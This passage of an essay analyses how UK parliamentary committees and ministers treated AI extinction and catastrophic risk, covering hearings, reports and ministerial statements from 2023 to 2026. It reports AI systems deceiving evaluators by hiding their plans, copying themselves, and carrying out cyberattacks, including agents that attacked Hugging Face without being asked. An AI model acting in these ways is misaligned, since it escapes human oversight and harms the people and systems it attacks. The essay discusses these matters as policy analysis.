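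That discussion takes up barely two pages. The committee cited these sources for the danger:

- Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce, had written in April, before his appointment, that "God-like AI" might cause the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race".
- Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, described how AI could help people create new biological or chemical weapons, escalate a conflict by accident or undermine nuclear deterrence.
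- Osborne thought the predictions could come true but saw the control of nuclear weapons as a model for preventing it.
- Cohen supplied the button on Mars. The committee left out his remark that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

On the other side, the committee quoted the White Paper, in which ministers had described existential risks as "high impact but low probability". Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, made the crowding-out objection, saying that a focus on AGI took "the oxygen out of the room" for any other discussion. Will Douglas Heaven, an editor at *MIT Technology Review*, suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is". This is a weak argument, because plenty of things that once sounded like bad science fiction, such as a bomb that could destroy a city, turned out to be real.

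The committee did not choose between the two sides, but it came close earlier in the report, when it concluded that people should not view AI as magic, or as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". That phrase combines three different properties, of which Cohen's argument requires only the last. His argument needs a machine that can act without instructions at every step, and the committee gave no reason to think that engineers would never build one.

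### Matt Clifford's two years

The committee also quoted Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the government on AI. In an interview that *The Times* reported on 5 June 2023, he spoke of "really very dangerous threats to humans that could kill many humans, not all humans". He thought the progress he expected in AI models over the next two years could be enough to create such threats.

The committee placed Clifford's warning straight after Hogarth's sentence about the destruction of the human race and introduced it by saying that Clifford expected "such a prospect" to be realistic soon. But Clifford had been careful to say "not all humans", so his warning was about catastrophic risk rather than extinction. A reader who relied on the interim report could have thought that the Prime Minister's adviser expected extinction to become possible by 2025.

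Clifford's forecast was about what models would make possible, so the absence of an AI-assisted massacre by June 2025 does not refute it. In May 2025 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could give this help, and making such a weapon takes more than instructions. But a leading developer was taking the threat seriously within the two years Clifford had given, so his forecast looks reasonable.

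### After the interim report

The committee asked the government to explain how it would address each of the twelve challenges. It also wanted a short, tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws each year. On 25 October it took evidence on market, financial, privacy and safety risks from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Competition and Markets Authority, according to UK Parliament.

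Ministers turned down the committee's main request, an AI bill, by leaving it out of the King's Speech on 7 November. They published their written response to the committee on 16 November.

In the notice for its next hearing, *Prime Minister's representative to AI Summit questioned on UK approach* (2023), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee contrasted the summit, which had dealt with frontier AI and "potentially existential threats", with its own interim report, which had set out twelve challenges concerning the "real world effects of AI right now". That description fits most of the challenges but seems to overlook the twelfth.

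### The questioning of Clifford and Mian

Clifford, who had been one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, appeared on 8 November with Emran Mian, a senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Clark opened with questions about the meaning of "safety". According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford divided it into two parts. The first was what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and the second was whether they act as their users intend. Clark pressed him on whether bias counted as a safety risk, and Clifford said that it did.

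Later he conceded that governments disagreed about his broad definition. He named the definition as one of three large questions that the 28 governments at the Bletchley summit had left open, along with whether companies should publish their most powerful models for anyone to use and how to include countries that could not afford to build their own.

Clifford based his case for urgency on the rising cost of training models. He said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, that he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost between ten and a hundred times as much, and that nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do. He thought the risk from the models of November 2023 was "relatively low". OpenAI's chief executive had already said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and outside estimates suggest that no company released a model trained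 with ten times as much computing power as GPT-4 until early 2025. Clifford was therefore right that training would scale up, but somewhat early in his timing.

Butler raised the complaint that some organisations had felt left out of the summit. Mian thought reports of a split between civil society groups worried about present risks and companies worried about extinction were "massively oversold". He said that the companies did a lot of work on bias, and that some risks called long-term might not be. Clifford gave an example from the summit, where researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice to someone whose words suggested they were working class.

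Nine companies had agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford told Butler that the agreement was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The government had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because it wanted to test each model in the form that the public would use. Metcalfe asked whether a model could learn dangerous secrets from the officials testing it. Clifford said the companies had agreed not to record the officials' inputs or use them in future versions.

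This kind of testing suits the misuse that worried Clifford most, since an expert can ask a model for help with a biological attack and check its answer. In January Cohen had told the same committee that tests would not help much against a system clever enough to hide its plans. During the long opening exchanges about the summit, nobody put that objection to Clifford or asked him about his remark in June.

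Clark wrote to the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, two days after the hearing, and Donelan replied on 24 November, according to UK Parliament. She and Sarah Munby, her department's most senior official, gave evidence in person on 13 December, according to the inquiry's page on UK Parliament.

### The final report

The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called a general election. It kept the twelve challenges. On the last, it said that existential risk might not be an immediate concern but that policymakers should not ignore it.

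The committee was more worried about the voluntary agreement Clifford had described. That spring, the press reported that the AI Safety Institute could not get access to some companies' models before release, and the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. It no longer called for an immediate bill, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing regulators proved insufficient.

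Clark left the Commons at the July election, which the Conservatives lost. The new Labour government replied to his committee in January 2025. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

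## The House of Lords committees on language models and on weapons

The Lords Communications Committee's inquiry was narrower than the Science Committee's. It opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), and covered only the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT over the next three years. Few of the people who feared extinction expected it that soon, so the time limit partly determined how the committee would treat the subject. Baroness Stowell, the chair, had complained of scaremongering in the July debate, but she herself asked witnesses about existential risk.

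### The hearing of 12 September 2023

She did not do so at the first hearing. The transcript in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) contains no question or answer about extinction or existential risk. Ian Hogarth, chair of the government's AI taskforce, was one of the witnesses, but nobody asked him about his April warning of "God-like AI".

Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality over the next three years. Hogarth thought AI was underhyped. He said that the computing power used for a single model had grown a hundred-million-fold in a decade and might grow another millionfold in the next, or about fourfold a year. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that publishes models for others to adapt, thought the race to build larger models was distracting people from small, specialised ones that would matter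 just as much. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, was most worried about mass disinformation, disruption to jobs and large cyberattacks. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was more concerned about the power of a few technology companies.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had run the NHS's Covid testing service, asked Hogarth why his advisory board had no ethicist. She said he seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force". Hogarth replied that he had been in the job for 11 weeks and had started with national security because AI might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called this "just a sequencing challenge" and said that opportunities would come later. His answer covered catastrophic misuse, but not whether the taskforce was also preparing for a system that escaped human control. He had, however,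 recruited Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to the board.

The witnesses' most useful disagreement about extreme risk was over open models, which anyone can download and alter. Hogarth said that nobody could recall such a model after its release, and that criminals had already adapted image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Brooks accepted that open models carried serious risks but said a model could be both open and safe if developers, chatbot providers and social media platforms each added protections. This may work for a fake photograph, which a platform can detect and remove, but it is much less reassuring for instructions on making a pathogen, because a terrorist running the model on a private computer doesn't need a platform. Brooks expected that developers of the most powerful models would have to test them for such abilities before release.

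### Blunsom and Russell on existential risk

A week later Stowell asked Phil Blunsom whether language models presented a limited risk or an existential one. Blunsom was an Oxford professor and the chief scientist of Cohere, a company that sells language models. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September, he defined existential risk as the risk of human extinction and said the risk from language models was limited. He did not think they called for a national response on the scale of the response to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

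Stuart Russell said he "would not completely disagree" about existing models. But he called them "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence, and said researchers were working quickly on the missing pieces. Some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years left to decide what to do. He was more cautious, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than twenty.

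Blunsom and Russell were therefore mostly answering different questions. A person can believe today's chatbots are harmless and still fear what their makers will build next.

When Stowell asked what else AI was missing, Russell named long-term planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors a thousand commands a second would be planning less than a tenth of a second into the future if it looked 70 commands ahead. People can plan much further ahead because they plan in layers. Someone decides to attend a committee in London, then chooses a train, and only much later decides which foot to move first. Russell said that a machine that could plan this way would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

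Russell also described a disaster that would not require superintelligence. Researchers had shown that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high together without communicating. He said systems that talked to hundreds of millions of people might similarly make Western countries and China gradually more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour peer, told him, "It frightened the life out of me." The comparison is incomplete, because the pricing programs were rewarded for higher profits, and Russell did not say what would reward a chatbot for causing hostility. A company might accidentally reward hostility if it rewarded the chatbot for keeping people's attention, since angry people often keep reading.

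Harding then returned to dangers that might appear within three years. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it handled, and called the increase in risk small to moderate. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that tracks disinformation, said a campaign like Russia's in the 2016 American election, which had cost at least $10 million, might now cost $1,000.

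The witnesses disagreed most about regulation. Anley wanted the government to start by carrying out its White Paper. Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, as a nuclear power company must show that its reactor is extremely unlikely to fail. He suggested forbidding certain behaviour outright, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to recall any released system that did one of these things.

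Russell did not think developers could guarantee that a language model would never copy itself, so his rule could have kept the most capable models off the market for years. He accepted this because he thought regulators should decide what safety requires rather than settle for what companies can already achieve. Someone who thought the danger remote would consider the rule far too strict.

### Definitions and thresholds

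The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. The committee took its scale of harm from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies that could strike Britain, and treated existential risk as a separate category.

| Type of danger | Threshold | Judgement for three years | Judgement for ten years |
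|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate security risks, such as cybercrime, terrorism and disinformation | Minor to moderate: up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most pressing dangers | Not given |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds | Not likely, but possible | Not given |
| Existential risk | A global threat to human life | Almost certain not to happen | Highly likely not to happen |

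The threshold for a catastrophe is low compared with those in the wider debate. Covid killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and a disaster with less than a hundredth of that toll could qualify. The committee was also inconsistent about whether the deaths and the financial losses both had to occur. Either was enough in its main discussion, but its summary joined them with "and". A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic under the main discussion's definition but not under the summary's.

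The committee on language models thought a catastrophe could happen in three main ways. A model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical agent, more advanced models might carry out destructive cyberattacks, or a model connected to the power or water supply might suddenly fail. The best evidence was about biological attacks. In 2023 researchers found that chatbots could name pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise the alarm. The committee noted that an attacker would still need materials, some expertise and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

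Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that such a catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the new AI Safety Institute to publish the technical routes to catastrophe and their warning signs as an immediate priority. It also recommended compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be naive.

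### How likely the committee thought extinction was

The committee said in its summary that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". It was more careful in the body of the report, where it called the danger "highly disputed" and gave it a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)".

British intelligence analysts also use the terms "remote chance", "highly likely" and "almost certain" in their probability yardstick, where they mean up to about 5%, about 80% to 90%, and 95% or more. If the committee used the words in this sense, it was allowing a chance of up to 5% that existential risks would materialise within three years, and of 10% to 20% that they would within ten. The ten-year risk is higher than the 5% chance of a crash that Lord Fairfax thought would keep anyone off an aeroplane. It is hard to see how someone who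 believed the risk was that high could call the concern exaggerated.

The committee may have been using the words more loosely, and the word "materialise" is also unclear. It could mean that a disaster happens, or only that somebody builds a system capable of causing one. A 10% to 20% chance by 2034 is much less alarming in the second sense, although it would still be a good reason to prepare.

The committee cited no direct estimate of the probability of such a disaster. Blunsom and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had spoken about existing models, which the researchers thought were meaningfully different from anything that could threaten humanity's existence. Owen Larter of Microsoft expected AI safety to mature. The committee quoted Russell's remark about twenty years but left out his colleagues' figure of five years.

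It also cited surveys giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If only human-level AI could cause an existential disaster, the chance of such a disaster by 2035 would be below 10%, which fits the committee's judgement fairly well. But a month before the committee reported, AI Impacts published a much larger survey, in which researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

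### The call for a rebalance

The committee thought the government had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety. Lord Kamall, a Conservative member, made a similar complaint to McLean, according to UK Parliament. She replied that the public rhetoric had changed but the work was still balanced. Dame Wendy Hall, who had also given evidence to the Science Committee, told the Lords that the government had entered a "tunnel of safety and security risks" and was neglecting skills, businesses' use of AI, and workers whose jobs AI disrupted.

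The spending figures in the committee's own report partly support McLean. Ministers allocated £100 million to the AI Safety Institute for 2023–25. In the same year they announced £1.4 billion for a supercomputer and other computing facilities to serve researchers and businesses as well as safety work. The change the committee described was therefore mostly in attention and staff. Such a change can still matter, because a small department can pursue only a few priorities at once.

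The committee's best argument was that Britain would struggle to lead on safety without a strong AI industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said people often learned the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models. A country whose best engineers had moved abroad would also find it harder to test foreign models. But commercial skill doesn't guarantee safe products, and companies competing for customers have a reason to spend less time on tests. The committee recognised this when it asked for compulsory testing.

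So although it wanted ministers to talk less about extreme danger, it also gave them urgent work to do on it.

### Lord Strasburger's objection

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than nine months after its publication and under a Labour government. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that Stowell opened by repeating that AI would not cause "societal collapse, as some of the gloomiest commentators suggest". She also called for better early warning of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and failures of critical infrastructure.

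Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, worried more about losing control of AI than about its misuse. He had once asked Geoffrey Hinton for good news about AI, and Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76." Strasburger said that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk, and inferred that the committee had not taken that risk very seriously.

The seven paragraphs make up less than 3% of the report. Another 19 deal with catastrophic risk and the spread of dangerous models, bringing the total on extreme dangers to about 10%. That seems reasonable for an inquiry into the next three years, a period in which the committee thought an existential disaster almost certainly would not happen. Strasburger joked that three years was "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer", but did not mention that the committee also thought such a disaster highly unlikely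 within ten years.

Strasburger's main argument was that humanity would get no second chance, so a very low probability did not justify hoping for the best. He quoted Lord Rees, who had compared precautions against catastrophe to fire insurance on a house. The comparison supports taking precautions against a disaster that will probably never happen. A sprinkler system would be a better comparison, because insurance helps the owner rebuild after a fire and nobody could rebuild after extinction. Like Lord Ravensdale's argument about tail risk, this one lacks a reliable probability, but Strasburger asked only what steps the government was taking, which would be a sensible question even if the danger were very small.

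The strongest support for him comes from an example in the committee's own report. The seatbelt was invented in 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear one until 1983. If governments can take that long to act on a simple safety device, a danger being ten years away is a poor reason to wait. This was the main weakness of the three-year limit, since work on rules the country would need in 2034 might have to start well before then.

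Griffiths, who had served on the committee, welcomed the speech. He said that at the start of the inquiry he had disagreed with its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, who urged members to focus on the positive side of AI. Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said AI "could pose an extinction risk to humanity" and needed rules, as medicine and defence did. Viscount Camrose, who had been the minister for AI during the inquiry and now spoke for the Conservative opposition, called the warnings from Strasburger, Griffiths and Kamall "a very good corrective". Griffiths, Knight and Camrose did not answer the complaint about the seven paragraphs.

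The committee had partly answered it in advance by writing that the government "retains a duty to monitor all eventualities". It had also said it hoped concerns about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. Strasburger told the House he was "not happy to rely on hope".

### The forecast in October 2026

The three years covered by the committee's judgement end in February 2027. By October 2026 nobody had shown that AI had caused 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of damage in Britain, so its judgement that a catastrophe was unlikely had held up so far. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy £1.9 billion, a loss the committee would have called "significant". No public evidence showed that AI had played an important part in the attack.

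AI's abilities changed much more than the casualty figures. In early 2024 the committee wrote that models that could move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated attacks did not yet exist, though it would not rule out a sudden advance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, people stepped in for a few important decisions, and only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 went further, because nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to carry it out. Russell had told the committee that an AI system that broke into another computer system should be recalled immediately.

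The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, also began to measure some of the warning signs the committee had wanted. In December 2025 it reported that the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves, up from about 5% in 2023. It ran the tests in simplified conditions, so they do not show that a model could spread across the real internet. But developers seemed further from giving the guarantee Russell had asked for than they had in 2023.

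Part of what Russell had said was missing also began to appear. An AI agent that works on a computer can write a plan in ordinary language and then carry out each step with a few commands, without having to control a motor a thousand times a second. This is a simple form of the layered planning he described. Agents still lost track of long projects and were much less capable in the physical world.

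Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about whether the committee judged existential risk correctly. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of extinction within three years at 5% and another at 0.01%. Their forecasts gave survival a 95% and a 99.99% chance, so three years of survival are only about 1.05 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Survival is also the only result anyone could have recorded. The committee's ten-year judgement covers the period to 2034.

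The committee hoped that concern would decline, but AI researchers' median estimate of the danger doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

### The AI in Weapon Systems Committee

A temporary Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December that year. The report was mostly about how to define autonomous weapons, keep people in control of them and buy them responsibly. The committee's members included Lord Fairfax, who made the fullest case for extinction risk in the July debate, and Lord Browne, who had called AI "potentially existential" in passing. Two other members, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Houghton, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, did not make extinction the main subject of a speech in that debate.

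The committee discussed extreme risk in connection with nuclear weapons. It feared that AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, or that an enemy might hack a system or corrupt its training data. It wanted Britain to lead international efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. Such a ban goes further than a promise that a person will always decide whether to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted a more convincing system might have passed the warning on, and a promise that a person would make the launch decision would not have stopped leaders from choosing to retaliate.

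## How ministers answered Parliament, June to November 2023

Ministers had mentioned existential risk in writing before either House held its main debate on AI. Their White Paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), proposed a central team to monitor dangers that might fall between regulators' remits. The team would watch for existential risks from AGI and for biosecurity risks, both of which ministers classed as "high impact but low probability".

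They did not say there how low the probability was, but added that their approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". A government would have to tolerate far less risk of extinction than of a chatbot giving wrong answers, because nobody could undo extinction.

The rest of the plan was poorly suited to extreme risk. Ministers were relying on existing regulators, but they admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. The central team could suggest widening a regulator's remit, but it would not be a regulator itself. Officials knew about the alignment problem that Lord Fairfax later raised. They wrote that developers were trying to build alignment theory into their models and that government would have to work closely with researchers.

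Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, signed the foreword. She listed physical harm, threats to national security and damage to mental health among the risks. She argued against legislating at first because haste might place undue burdens on businesses.

Chloe Smith, covering Donelan's maternity leave, answered science questions in the Commons on 3 May. The worries LBC reported from that session were about faked images in elections, global standards and moral dilemmas like those in medicine. Three weeks later Downing Street referred to "existential threats" in *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), and peers soon asked ministers what this meant for policy.

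### Camrose and Lord Reid on 26 June

Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a Crossbencher and former Bishop of Oxford, asked what the government was doing to reach a global agreement on regulating advanced AI. Viscount Camrose, the junior minister responsible for AI, pointed to the autumn summit. Harries then suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a possible model, and asked about China. Camrose answered the question about China but did not respond to the suggestion about the agency (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

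Camrose made his best-known remark of the day, "Opinions vary but the risk is there", in reply to Lord Reid of Cardowan, a former Labour Home Secretary. Reid said that AI would be more intelligent than people "within a very short period" but would lack empathy. He argued that anything without empathy was by definition psychopathic and would "achieve its ends by any means". He wanted an ethical framework for regulation before the technology became impossible to control.

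Reid's definition of a psychopath is too broad, because it would also cover a pocket calculator, which has no empathy. His conclusion is close to Stuart Russell's more careful argument that a capable system sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out. Camrose didn't question any of this. He said that people broadly understood the risks "as to whether and when AI becomes more intelligent than humans", and then that opinions varied but the risk was there. He could have meant the risk that AI will become more intelligent than humans, or the risk of what it will do afterwards.

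In his next sentence, Camrose said that unless the world took due account of the risks, "the scenario that the noble Lord paints will become reality". Taken literally, he was predicting that without international action there would be an uncontrollable machine that would stop at nothing. That is a much stronger claim than "low probability". But peers do not have to give notice of supplementary questions, and Camrose was answering on the spot, so his words are poor evidence that the government had revised its estimate.

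Lord Kirkhope, a Conservative, had the opposite fear, warning that there might be "nothing to fear but fear itself" and that overregulation could deprive the country of the benefits of AI. Camrose agreed with him too, saying he was absolutely right about the benefits but that the risks were also considerable.

### Scully on 29 June

Three days later Paul Scully, a minister in the same department, closed the Commons debate. He said that the White Paper would allow the government to manage "emerging and unforeseen risks", and that the summit would consider "frontier systems". He did not use the words "existential" or "extinction" in his speech, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in full.

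Few MPs had given Scully a reason to say more. Alex Davies-Jones had used the word "existential" once, and Scully dismissed her speech as "word soup". He said Greg Clark's advice to keep a cool head went to the heart of the matter.

"Unforeseen" was an odd word if Scully meant it to cover human extinction, because his department had foreseen existential risk in March. He may have been thinking of other things. He spoke longest about the White Paper's framework and international cooperation, and he defended the White Paper as "very much in date because of its flexibility".

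### Sunak before the Liaison Committee

The Prime Minister spoke about existential risk to MPs on 4 July, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. Clark asked him what he saw as the biggest danger of AI. According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023), Sunak sorted the risks into four categories and set national security apart from them:

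- large changes to society and the economy
- misuse, such as misinformation, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material
- "tool use", in which models act in the real world
- "capability overhangs"

A capability overhang is an ability that a model already has but nobody has discovered. In 2022, for example, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that telling a language model to think step by step, without changing the model itself, raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18% to 79%.

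Sunak said this last category "kind of trends into the area of more existential risk", because people did not yet understand what the models might be able to do. That uncertainty is a reason to test models carefully, but it isn't yet a reason to fear extinction, since an undiscovered ability could just as easily be harmless and Sunak did not describe how one might lead to disaster. His third category came closer to describing a mechanism, because a system that can act in the world has at least some means of doing harm.

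LBC's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* (2023) reported Rishi Sunak as saying that existential risk must be taken seriously. He may well have thought so, but the transcript of his answer contains only a vaguer remark about a trend.

Clark asked Sunak which countries would attend the summit. He did not press him on extinction risk, although in January he had heard Michael Cohen explain how a system might come to kill everyone. Sunak said that "like-minded countries" would talk first and that an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency was a long way off. Eight days earlier, Camrose had told the Lords that he did not envisage excluding China from discussions of frontier risks, and the government later invited it.

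Clark asked only five of the hearing's 114 numbered questions. The New Statesman (2023) called the hearing a perfect example of how not to run a select committee, because nobody had time to develop a line of questioning or hear Sunak's full replies.

Clark's last two questions were about legislation. Sunak would not say whether the King's Speech would include an AI bill, and thought the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation". The possible safeguards he listed included "the reporting and licensing of large training runs", the long computations that produce a new model. When Clark objected that the companies themselves were calling for legislation, Sunak replied that they wanted governments to put guardrails in place and had so far been very cooperative.

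Licensing is an odd example of a measure that needs no law. Companies can report training runs voluntarily, but a licence restrains nobody unless it is illegal to proceed without one. The department was asked in a written question on 12 July what it was doing to implement the idea. Scully answered on 20 July that new measures "could include" reporting and licensing, but that the government must rigorously evaluate any proposal first (Parallel Parliament).

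### Questions to Sunak in the chamber

Backbenchers who questioned Sunak in the Commons chamber in 2023 asked about other dangers or about AI in general. According to the transcript on Streetguide, Matt Warman said in the June debate that he had used Prime Minister's Questions a few weeks earlier to ask which regions and parts of the economy AI would affect most.

On 13 July, after Sunak's statement on the NATO summit, Luke Evans asked what leaders had discussed about AI. He gave the example of faked videos of President Zelensky (Parallel Parliament, *Luke Evans*, 2023). He afterwards wrote that he was pleased to hear Britain would host a global summit.

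Saqib Bhatti, another Conservative, raised AI at Prime Minister's Questions on 13 September. He describes his question as being about encouraging AI's potential while protecting society through suitable regulation (Saqib Bhatti, 2023). Sunak agreed that the country needed guardrails both to "make the most of the opportunities of AI" and to deal with the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Saqib Bhatti*, 2023).

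These were friendly questions from the government's own side, and a Prime Minister has little reason to bring up extinction when a colleague asks about guardrails. The format also left less room to press the point, since a backbencher at Prime Minister's Questions normally gets one question and no follow-up, whereas Clark asked five in a row at the Liaison Committee.

### Camrose's promise of 24 July

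Camrose gave his fullest answer on extreme risk at the end of the Lords debate in July. He said that some potential risks were hard to measure, "such as the possibility of super-intelligence putting humanity in danger", and that the government should consider them carefully and, "where appropriate", address them (Parallel Parliament).

Later in the speech he told peers that the government was speeding up work on the central functions proposed in the White Paper. These would allow it to rigorously "identify, monitor and respond to" AI risks, including the existential and biosecurity risks that he said Lord Fairfax and Lord Anderson, respectively, had raised.

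Ministers had promised four months earlier that a central team would monitor existential and biosecurity risks "in a rigorous, coherent and balanced way", and Camrose's sentence follows theirs closely. Fairfax and Anderson had therefore not won a concession, though a listener could have thought so. Ministers customarily attach peers' names to the points in a reply, and Camrose said at the start that he would try to do so.

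The promise sounded a little stronger than it had in March, because Camrose left out the phrase "low probability" and said that work on the central functions was accelerating. He did not say what the government would do if the team concluded that an existential risk was growing.

The government did set up the team. It said in its February 2024 response to the White Paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that it was recruiting specialists from several disciplines to assess and monitor "existing and emerging risks" across the economy.

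Lord Ravensdale, who had moved the motion, closed the July debate. He said that Fairfax's speech had reminded him of a conversation about AI with his eight-year-old, who had told him, "We should stop inventing it, Daddy." Ravensdale himself hoped to see an AI bill in the King's Speech, or at least some concrete steps, and much more involvement by Parliament.

### Whether the Prime Minister had changed his mind

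On 26 June, Lord Clement-Jones asked Camrose how he could reconcile a "tentative and voluntary" White Paper with the Prime Minister's statement that unregulated AI posed an existential threat, and whether to expect "a screeching U-turn". On 24 July, he said that Sunak "seems to oscillate between various narratives". The government had proposed an almost entirely voluntary approach one month, he said, and shortly afterwards Sunak was talking about existential risk. Sunak also wanted Britain to be both a global hub for AI and a world leader in its safety.

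Lord Bassam, who spoke for Labour in the same debate, said that ministers had been "slow to wake up to the dangers" and that their strategy had not dealt with the risks well enough. Bassam said that Sunak therefore "had to change tack", and asked where he would end up.

In June, Camrose answered that the White Paper had three starting points: it should not duplicate the work of existing regulators, it should not single out particular technologies when they were changing so fast, and it should remain "agile and adaptive". He told Clement-Jones that the country was already seeing the benefits of adapting. In July he repeated that the approach was "designed to adapt", and added that Clement-Jones had noted this himself. Clement-Jones had called the White Paper's policy "toothless exhortation" in his speech, and had said nothing about it being designed to adapt.

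The complaint is partly unfair. The White Paper already referred to existential risk, so Sunak did not contradict it by raising the subject in May. A government can also consistently believe that a danger is grave and want to investigate it before legislating.

Between March and July, the danger went from an item on a monitoring team's list to a main reason for an international summit, while the proposed rules stayed almost the same. Clement-Jones found the two hard to reconcile. Ministers had designed the rules around how each sector used AI, but a model that escaped its developer's control would be dangerous before any sector had used it.

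Ministers could also call their approach flexible whether or not they changed it. To show that it could adapt to extreme risk, they would have had to say in advance what evidence would make them legislate. The White Paper contains something like this for a different measure, a legal duty on regulators to have regard to its principles. Ministers said they would not introduce that duty if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles effectively without it. Camrose offered no similar test for the most powerful models in either exchange.

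Ministers could fairly point out that by July they had put £100 million into a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the Prime Minister, and had called a summit, and that neither step required a law. Clement-Jones was not persuaded, and he was still criticising the government in 2024, when PoliticsHome asked him about the official response to the White Paper consultation.

### The speech at the Royal Society

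Sunak was much more explicit in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He warned first about terrorists, criminals and chemical or biological weapons, then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could completely lose control of AI, through the kind of AI called superintelligence. He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

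In July he had told MPs only that one category of risk shaded into existential risk. In October he named loss of control as the mechanism and said what could result. He also hedged more carefully, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the danger now, that experts disagreed, and that some thought it would never happen.

Sunak gave two reasons for acting that peers had also given in July. He said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" however unlikely the risks were, which was Ravensdale's main point about tail risk. He also said leaders had to listen when so many of the biggest developers warned about their own technology, much as Fairfax had argued. Nothing in the speech shows that Sunak got either idea from the Lords, and both were common by then.

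Sunak and Ravensdale also agreed that a government needs to understand AI to regulate it effectively, but they disagreed about when to legislate. Ravensdale had called for research and new legal powers together. Sunak asked how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and concluded that Britain should not rush to regulate. Instead, it would test models in a new AI Safety Institute.

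A reasonable answer to Sunak's question is that some laws are useful precisely when people don't understand a product. Drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine, and Parliament could require this without knowing what any particular trial would find. A short law could similarly have required companies to submit their most powerful models to the institute, and it would not have needed to define a dangerous model. Sunak said in the same speech that companies should not be "marking their own homework", which is a good argument for such a law.

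MPs could not question him about this in the chamber the following week, when the summit took place. The parliamentary session had ended on the day of the speech, and neither House sat again until the King's Speech on 7 November.

### Donelan's statement of 9 November

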